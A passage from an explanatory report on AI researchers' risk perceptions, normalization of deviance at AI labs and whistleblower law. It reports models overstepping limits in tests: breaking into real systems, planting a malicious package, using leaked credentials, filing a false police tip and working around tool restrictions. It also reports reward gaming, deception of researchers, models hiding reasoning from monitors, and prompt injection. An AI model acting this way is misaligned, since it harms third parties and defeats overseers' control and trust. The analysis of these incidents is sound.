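O'Donovan and colleagues' result seems to contradict Grace's. Only 3% of their respondents named existential risk as their main worry, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people will use it. Most respondents (87%) said AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

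A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, O'Donovan's team describes the survey answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk today, not as predictions. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers consider a catastrophe possible but rarely think about it.

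The open question may be more useful for predicting whether researchers would flag a risk, because nothing prompts a researcher looking at a strange test result to consider human extinction. If she seldom thinks about alignment, she is less likely to connect the result with it, whatever probability of extinction she would give when asked. However, the 3% and 4% figures probably understate how many researchers would make the connection, because the question asked for only one worry.

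The expert panel's 2026 forecasts can't show whether opinion has changed since these surveys. The forecasts cover any AI-related catastrophe, which could include a deliberate attack, and their threshold of killing a tenth of humanity is lower than extinction.

### Why do researchers disagree?

Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. The panel's median forecast was five times higher if AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030 than if it remained a capable assistant. Panelists explained that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Two researchers who agree about how dangerous a powerful system would be could therefore give very different estimates because they expect it at different times.

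Grace and colleagues' respondents don't seem to have reasoned this way. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction stayed at 5%. They may have thought that an earlier arrival was no more dangerous, or 5% may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but not impossible."

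Field suggests instead that many skeptics doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. For the alignment problem itself, the figure was 33%. Of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

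Those figures don't show that learning the terms makes people worried, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Field ran a more direct test of whether reading changes opinions by giving each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed. With only 87 people left at that point in the survey, he could have missed a modest effect, and one short text is a weak test of what a semester's course might do.

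Safety researchers in Field's study agreed much less than academics or people in industry that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The decimals suggest that only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that supported the study.

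People choose safety research partly because they are worried, so the gap doesn't show that the work makes them worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how large the effect of self-selection can be. At an event at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% before the speakers began, ten times the figure from Grace and colleagues' survey. Attendees answered a slightly different question more than two years later, but most of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

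Where researchers work seems to affect their risk estimates less than one might expect. Grace reports median estimates of at least 5% among both academics and people in industry. The heads of some AI companies have given higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that people deny a danger whenever their income depends on it. A financial interest could still affect what someone does about the danger, by making it easier to believe that a careful company should build the technology before a careless one does.

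### What Alberta's engineers thought about climate change

An earlier dispute among engineers shows how professional identity can support opposite conclusions about a large, uncertain risk. In *Science or Science Fiction?*, Lefsrud and Meyer (2012) analyzed how 1,077 engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, an oil-dependent Canadian province, viewed climate change. The largest group, 36%, saw humans as the main cause and supported the Kyoto Protocol on emissions. Another 24% saw the changes as natural cycles, and 10% stressed the economic damage regulation could do. Those who resisted regulation tended to be more senior and to work in oil and gas.

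People on both sides presented themselves as the real experts. A geologist could point to millions of years of natural change, and an engineer to measured emissions. Their professions gave them ways to defend their views but didn't determine which views they held.

Canadian Consulting Engineer covered the same survey under a quite different headline, *Survey shows Alberta engineers want more action on climate change* (2008). It reported that most respondents said climate change was real and that only 32% thought the province's plan was adequate. As with the AI surveys, how worried these professionals seemed depended on what they were asked.

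Their answers suggest that technical training should not be treated as expertise on every related risk. Most of these engineers and geoscientists did not study the climate, and their views can be checked against climate scientists' research. Alignment risk has no separate, settled science against which to check AI researchers' views. These researchers know the most about how AI systems work, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting the systems' effects on the world.

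*Risk Management Approach Could Motivate Climate Change Action* (Lefsrud and Meyer, 2013) suggested that people who disagreed about the science might still agree to manage the risk. APEGBC's *Summary of Climate Change Survey Findings* (2017) gives this some support, reporting that 67% of the engineers and geoscientists who responded in British Columbia were interested in considering climate change in their work. An engineer can design a culvert for heavier floods without deciding what causes them. Similarly, an AI team could agree on what to do if a model resists correction, even if half the team thinks it never will.

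### Whose job is it?

Interviews with AI developers suggest that many of them define their job quite narrowly. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners and found that they spread responsibility across many people. They said that powerful organizations set the requirements, developers turn those requirements into working technology, and users and the machines themselves determine what happens. This division gives each developer some responsibility without making anyone clearly responsible for the result.

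Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* and found that they often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their responsibility or their power to answer. That can be a reasonable view of one person's job, because developers usually build a system from components other people made and then pass it on to others who adapt it. Someone who improves a component for training models may have no idea who will use it. But alignment failures could come from the way the parts work together, and everyone could do their own job properly without anyone checking the whole system.

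Other developers see a problem as their responsibility but can't do much about it. In *It's About Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Job insecurity and employers' incentives limited what participants could do, and even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns.

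Hunt interviewed software engineers about cases in health care, transport and the nuclear industry. Her interviewees wanted to uphold professional standards even if they suffered for it, which suggests that software engineers can have a strong professional identity without a license. Some experienced engineers took their concerns to regulators or professional bodies. Some junior ones kept quiet, raised the matter discreetly with colleagues or gave in to threats from managers. Hunt was studying whistleblowing, so people who had never considered a danger their responsibility were unlikely to appear in her cases.

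None of these studies was mainly about alignment risk. The concerns they recorded, such as surveillance, privacy and falsified tests, are easier to recognize than a model with unintended aims. Developers who feel that a biased product is outside their control will probably feel the same about a danger that depends on future systems.

### Blind spot, expert judgment or group norm?

Researchers' low concern could be a blind spot. Their training rewards measurable results on existing systems, while alignment risk mostly involves systems that don't exist yet. Many don't know the main arguments, but in Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who assumes that worried people don't understand the technology has little reason to learn what their concerns are.

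Researchers' skepticism about catastrophic risk could equally be good judgment. People who build AI systems see how often those systems fail in ordinary ways, and they have watched outsiders read far too much into a demonstration. They may know the argument for instrumental convergence under another name, or reject it because it treats a trained model as a single-minded planner. Field measured familiarity with terms from the alignment literature, so a researcher who had thought carefully about the problem but hadn't read that literature would have looked uninformed.

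High concern may also be a group norm among safety researchers, who read the same papers, often train in the same programs and depend on one another for jobs and references. Someone who joins a safety team and comes to think the risk is 0.1% may feel as awkward saying so as a product engineer would saying 20%. When members of such a group all give high estimates, those estimates may reflect one shared judgment rather than many independent ones.

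Some of the two groups' predictions might show which group is right, though shared opinions don't. Researchers who expect AI systems to resist correction and those who expect them to remain tools should predict different test results over the next few years. If they record their predictions in advance, at least some will turn out to be wrong. The results won't settle how likely extinction is, because a system could behave well for years and fail once it became more capable.

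Researchers can accept a duty to speak up about catastrophic risks from AI without first settling how serious those risks are. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least one respondent in five must have agreed with both.

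## Are AI developers growing used to warning signs?

Researchers who accept a duty to speak up still have to recognize a warning sign when they see one. Vaughan found that the shuttle's engineers gradually lost this ability, as damage that had once alarmed them became routine. Writers now apply her phrase, the normalization of deviance, to AI companies, and it is easy to stretch it to cover any safety decision one dislikes. A stricter test has four conditions:

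1. A group stated a standard in advance.
2. It repeatedly departed from that standard.
3. It came to interpret the departures as acceptable.
4. It took the absence of serious harm as proof of safety.

The Challenger case meets all four, since engineers kept accepting O-ring damage that the design ruled out, and each safe return seemed to prove them right.

Each condition rules out a different problem. A group that never had a standard can't drift from it, and a single departure may be a mistake. People who don't know about a departure can't have accepted it, while people who know a risk is high and take it anyway are gambling. Any of these problems could do as much damage as normalization, but the remedies differ. Better monitoring, for example, helps people who haven't noticed a problem much more than people who noticed it long ago and stopped worrying.

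### Trusting unreliable output

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies increasingly treat the output of language models as reliable when it isn't. He is mainly concerned with agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running code or deleting files. A model may misunderstand its instructions, and an attacker can hide new ones in a web page that the model reads, an attack called prompt injection. Rehberger wants security controls between a model's output and anything that acts on it. Instead, he writes, companies take a shortcut or drop human oversight, and when nothing bad happens, the shortcut becomes normal because "it worked last time."

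Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes enough economic harm to make headlines.

Rehberger has good evidence of departures. Agents have already formatted hard drives and wiped a production database, and more and more systems let them take consequential actions. The first condition is harder to establish. Distrusting unchecked input is an old rule of the security profession, but a company may never have promised to follow it. The evidence for the third condition is ambiguous. Companies sell agents while warning customers that an agent might compromise their computers. They may have come to see the danger as normal, or they may understand it well and be passing it on to the customer. To tell which, someone would have to know what people at a company said when they decided to remove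 a safeguard.

### Faults that had appeared before

Anthropic has published much more about its own decisions. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed one of its own.

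The models had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and were told they had no internet access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, when its researchers thought the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. The company had described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. For example, one earlier model had searched for users'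 credentials.

This is the closest parallel to the O-rings. Anthropic recorded a fault, kept developing more capable models, and then encountered a worse version of the fault that its pre-release tests had not predicted.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more ordinary example. The company trains models on many practice tasks and uses automated monitors to look for tasks that reward cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. Dennis Gioia had a similar problem with his recall files at Ford.

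The fourth condition fits less well, because Anthropic did not treat its luck as reassurance. After finding a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It also reran part of a near miss, which NASA couldn't do. One of the models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it kept attacking most of the time, so the good ending had probably been luck.

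The four incidents came from 481 million records, but most of those records gave a model little chance to do this kind of damage. The first stage of the search found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. A fault that occurs only under particular conditions will look rare if most of the data come from other conditions. The shuttle's joints also looked fairly reliable while most launches took place in warm weather.

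### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes less dramatic cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

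On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages at the time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

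Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The standard is clear enough, and Claude repeatedly departed from it. Whether anyone had come to accept the departures depends on what happened during those 81 days. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company found the problems during a review that began in July, but that doesn't establish when anyone first read the record of the false tip. If staff read it in July and let it wait, they may have stopped finding such behavior urgent. If they read it in October, they told the police promptly, but the company had been running agents on live websites for months without knowing what the agents were doing.

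Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. Both statements may be true, but the low impact in Philadelphia depended on a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. Comparing new cases with worse ones also resembles the shuttle reviews, in which engineers compared new damage with damage from earlier flights. But Anthropic did not conclude that its models were safe, and it said it was changing their training, so the case does not meet the fourth condition.

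The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer lapse. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging.

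The standard was explicit and the departure lasted eleven months, but if nobody knew the setting was wrong, nobody decided to accept the risk, and the third condition is not met. Because the logs are missing, a lack of known misuse would be very weak evidence that none occurred.

### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, specified the safeguards that the company's models would need as they became more capable. If the company couldn't keep up, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

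Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it also couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

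According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also rather negative at first but became more favorable. They point out that since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think admitting that it might not is better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

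Only the first condition clearly applies here. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the levels where it would have been hardest to follow, so there was no series of broken promises to get used to. It argued that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped alone, not that its models must be safe because they had not yet caused a catastrophe. That argument may be wrong or self-serving, but it differs from NASA's mistake about erosion and has more in common with the compromises over cost and schedule that Vaughan describes at NASA.

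One detail of the revision does look like moving a limit. The old policy had two thresholds for AI that can do AI research. The lower one was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and once a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and changed making that case from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry.

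The old promise may also have encouraged drift. Williams and Freund note that declaring a threshold crossed could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Without those consequences, staff may find it easier to say that a model is dangerous but harder to get a pause.

### When companies did stop

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes press reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human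 help.

This is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI's staff no longer notice warning signs. But the decision was made easier by the launch of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Outsiders also can't tell from the phrase "the bar" what the standard was or whether it had changed.

Anthropic has stopped work several times. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. After the July incidents it paused some tests and some training, then resumed most of them with new monitoring. Notimerica's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic's restrictions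 on testing have mostly become tighter, whereas NASA grew more tolerant of damage as the damage got worse.

But a restriction can become a formality, as happened when NASA repeatedly waived a constraint on shuttle launches. Anthropic's suspension is less likely to become one if the company says what evidence it needs before it restores access and lets someone else check that evidence.

### Learning or drift?

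Engineers often revise standards, and they should. For example, relaxing the early rules on recombinant DNA was a reasonable response to new evidence. Language models did little more than chat when Anthropic wrote its first policy, so leaving that policy unchanged now that models write and run code would be negligent. By this argument, critics are mistaking ordinary learning for moral decline.

Thiokol's engineers also thought they were learning, because they had an explanation for each anomaly. Someone who sees only the revised standard can't tell whether learning or drift led to the revision, and the people who revised it may not be able to tell either.

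Suppose a company promises not to release any model that ignores an instruction to stop in more than 1 of 1,000 tests. Its new model does so in 4, and the company raises the limit to 5. Staff may have a good explanation, such as a bug that kept the instruction from reaching the model in three of the four cases. But then they could fix the bug, rerun the tests and keep the old limit. Raising the limit also excuses future failures that have nothing to do with the bug.

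Records made at the time would help to distinguish the two.

| Record | Points to learning | Points to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the new standard | Before the results it applies to | Just after a model missed the old one |
| Reason for the change | A study that could have come out the other way | A deadline, or a lack of accidents |
| Dismissed warnings | A second person checked each reason | Reasons are missing or identical |
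| Exceptions | They expire | Someone keeps renewing them |
| Direction of changes | Some tighten the standard | Nearly all loosen it |

No single row is decisive. For example, a company can have a good reason to change a standard just after a model fails to meet it, but the study behind the change should then be unusually convincing.

Some of these records already exist. Anthropic lists past versions of its scaling policy and provides marked-up copies of the changes for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which removed the pause. The company has also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and search them for problems.

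Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, allows more outside scrutiny. For an initial eight weeks, METR can examine records of the break-ins and of other periods, and can talk to employees who have permission to share confidential information. With that access, METR could find out when staff first noticed a problem and what they said about it.

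### How AI differs from spaceflight

The O-ring standard came from the design of a physical joint and allowed no hot gas through. Language models have no comparable design specification. Developers expect every model to misbehave sometimes, so they have to choose a rate they can tolerate, and that rate is much easier to adjust than a limit of zero.

The standards are also only a few years old. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, and none has had time to find out which rules work, so frequent revision is weaker evidence of drift than it would be in a mature industry. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety, because the product changes so fast. NASA flew the same basic shuttle for years, but Anthropic found that more powerful models were already available by the time a laboratory study of biological risk had finished.

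The largest difference between Thiokol and an AI company is who writes the rules. A Thiokol engineer who objected to a launch could cite requirements that belonged to NASA, the customer, and that Thiokol could not waive by itself. A researcher at an AI company may have to cite a policy that her own managers wrote and can replace. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now make developers publish a safety framework, but the developers still decide much of what goes into it.

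## What have AI company staff done with their concerns, and what protects them?

Staff at AI companies have raised concerns internally, signed open letters, resigned publicly and talked to reporters anonymously. Internal objections are probably the most common, as they are in other industries, but outsiders seldom hear about them unless the employee and the company fall out.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing fits either account. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, argue that almost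 nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this, and that remaining staff will draw their own conclusions.

### From 13 signatures to 1,324

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sayidali and colleagues recount that the signers objected to confidentiality agreements so broad that staff could not voice their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signers feared weren't illegal yet. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

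A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324 a few days later and listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

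The signers of the first letter were criticizing their employers, while an Anthropic employee who signed the second was agreeing with the chief executive. The second letter is good evidence that concern is widespread at these companies, but much weaker evidence that 1,324 people would object to a decision by their own managers.

Employees can also learn from open letters what their colleagues think. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, staff who opposed some military uses of AI wrote that the government's strategy of dividing the companies worked only if "none of us know where the others stand." But in Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's experiment, dissenters in the room swayed students, while reports of earlier refusals did not, so a signed letter may do less to encourage dissent than one colleague who objects in the same meeting.

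### Resigning in public

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that the "world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) places him on the pretraining team, which handles the first stage of a model's training, not a safety team. In a post quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said OpenAI's staff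 had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were locked in a race to get there first.

Coxon worried that companies under pressure to race would later have to cut corners. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His warning is a forecast about incentives, which is harder to check than a report of a particular lapse, such as a skipped test.

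He also told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation. That is a good answer to people who dismiss such warnings as marketing, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. It shows he was probably sincere, but not that he was right. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have seen there.

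Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic then backed part of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

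Their posts are in some ways better evidence than the resignation, because both men work on the problem and kept working at the company after posting. They mainly confirmed what people at the company believe and how far the research has progressed. Marks also wrote that more senior employees were more worried. If he is right, AI developers differ from Alberta's engineers and geoscientists, whose more senior members tended to resist climate regulation.

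The companies' conduct that summer supported both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training after their models broke into real computer systems, but OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better.

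Coxon explained his resignation publicly, whereas Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. Coxon's resignation may have influenced senators. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said it was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in The Atlantic in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart people who "try to make good choices". He complained that the company had thrived by trial and error and was still rushing from one launch to the next. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that the inevitable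 failures would become more serious as the technology became more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It did not say whether Robinson had described the company fairly.

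### Two dozen people without names

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' unreleased models could be released safely. The report cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

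An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed out that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson denied that staff are worried. Anthropic's point about internal models is a fair objection to keeping the strongest models inside the companies, since models being tested internally caused some of the worst incidents of the summer.

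Two dozen sources make it unlikely that Mills was relying on a few disgruntled people. But readers can't tell how many of them worked at each company, what their jobs were or how many had seen the behavior themselves. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who think the safeguards are working.

### Speaking as what?

Nobody appealed to a professional code of ethics in the passages that journalists quoted. Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe and Marks about what "AI developers" believe, both as insiders who knew something the public didn't. The signers of the 2024 letter also based their claim on what they knew from working at the companies.

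Robinson came closest to appealing to a profession, though it was not his own. On running a dangerous technology carefully, he wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." In Davis's terms, he was asking AI developers to adopt a standard that nuclear engineers already share. The BART engineers could ask a professional society to investigate their case, but no equivalent body for AI staff appears in these accounts.

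Safety staff seem to speak up more than other engineers. At least five of the seven people described here worked on safety (Sharma, Hubinger, Marks, Robinson and the executive OpenAI fired), though safety staff are probably a much smaller share of the companies' employees. But they also see more of the evidence, their colleagues expect them to worry, and reporters are more interested when they quit. Coxon, a researcher outside the safety teams, reached the same conclusion, and the 1,324 signatures suggest that many others share some of the concern.

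As with the engineers' warnings in other industries, nobody has counted the staff who said nothing or who got a problem fixed quietly, so these cases can't show whether a stronger professional identity makes AI researchers more likely to speak up.

### What reporting costs

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, come from 15 industries and include that of David Lochridge, who warned about OceanGate's submersible. Beri and Baker give a range where the evidence was unclear.

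| What happened | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Someone retaliated | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

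These figures are a rough guide to what an AI researcher might face. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true share whose careers suffered could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The sample isn't random, because each case had to be well known and, by Beri and Baker's account, successful. Whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous, so the 13% anonymity figure is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general. Retaliation gets more news coverage than a concern that a manager welcomes, which probably pushes the career figures up. On the other hand, the sample leaves out people who lost their jobs and changed nothing. Only a fifth of the cases concerned safety violations, and none concerned AI.

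AI researchers may have more to lose than most whistleblowers. Beri and Baker note that leading developers pay very well and that the industry is small, so people know one another socially. They recommend that a government office pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their reports. American financial regulators pay 10–30%, and Beri and Baker suggest perhaps a larger share for AI.

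A reward of that kind would do little for the people in this section. California's AI safety law caps most penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of one would be at most $300,000, while Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million. Staff would get no reward if the company had broken no law, because there would be no penalty to share.

### Is a lawful danger enough?

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and most protections for private employees cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, which may not include creating a catastrophic risk. The table compares the main laws relevant to AI staff and one federal bill.

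| Law | Whom it covers | Does a lawful danger count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the harm could be catastrophic |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody, since lawmakers removed its whistleblower section | No |
| New York's Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Yes |
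| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | People who work with AI providers | Only if it also breaches the act |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI employees; a later version adds contractors | Yes |

**California.** SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. A few months before it passed, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had named whistleblower protection as a key way to learn what AI companies keep to themselves. The law applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits this to three kinds of danger:

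- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The last of these covers alignment risk fairly directly. The researcher imagined earlier, who thought her test results meant a 5% chance of catastrophe, would probably count as a covered employee because she tests models for dangerous behavior. She would need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger was real, a much easier standard to meet than De George's, which requires evidence that would convince an impartial observer. She could report directly to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. But the danger must be "specific and substantial", and a court might decide that 5% is too speculative.

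SB 53 would not protect an employee who went to a newspaper. The law's text, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues, but not to the press or the public. It would therefore not have protected Coxon's post on X, even if his work on pretraining had made him a covered employee.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that nobody yet knows how many employees the law covers. A broad reading might include everyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only part of the safety team. The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. An engineer on a product team who notices the same strange behavior in a model as a safety researcher does may be protected only if he reports a violation of law. SB 53 therefore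 gives the most protection to people whose jobs already include raising concerns.

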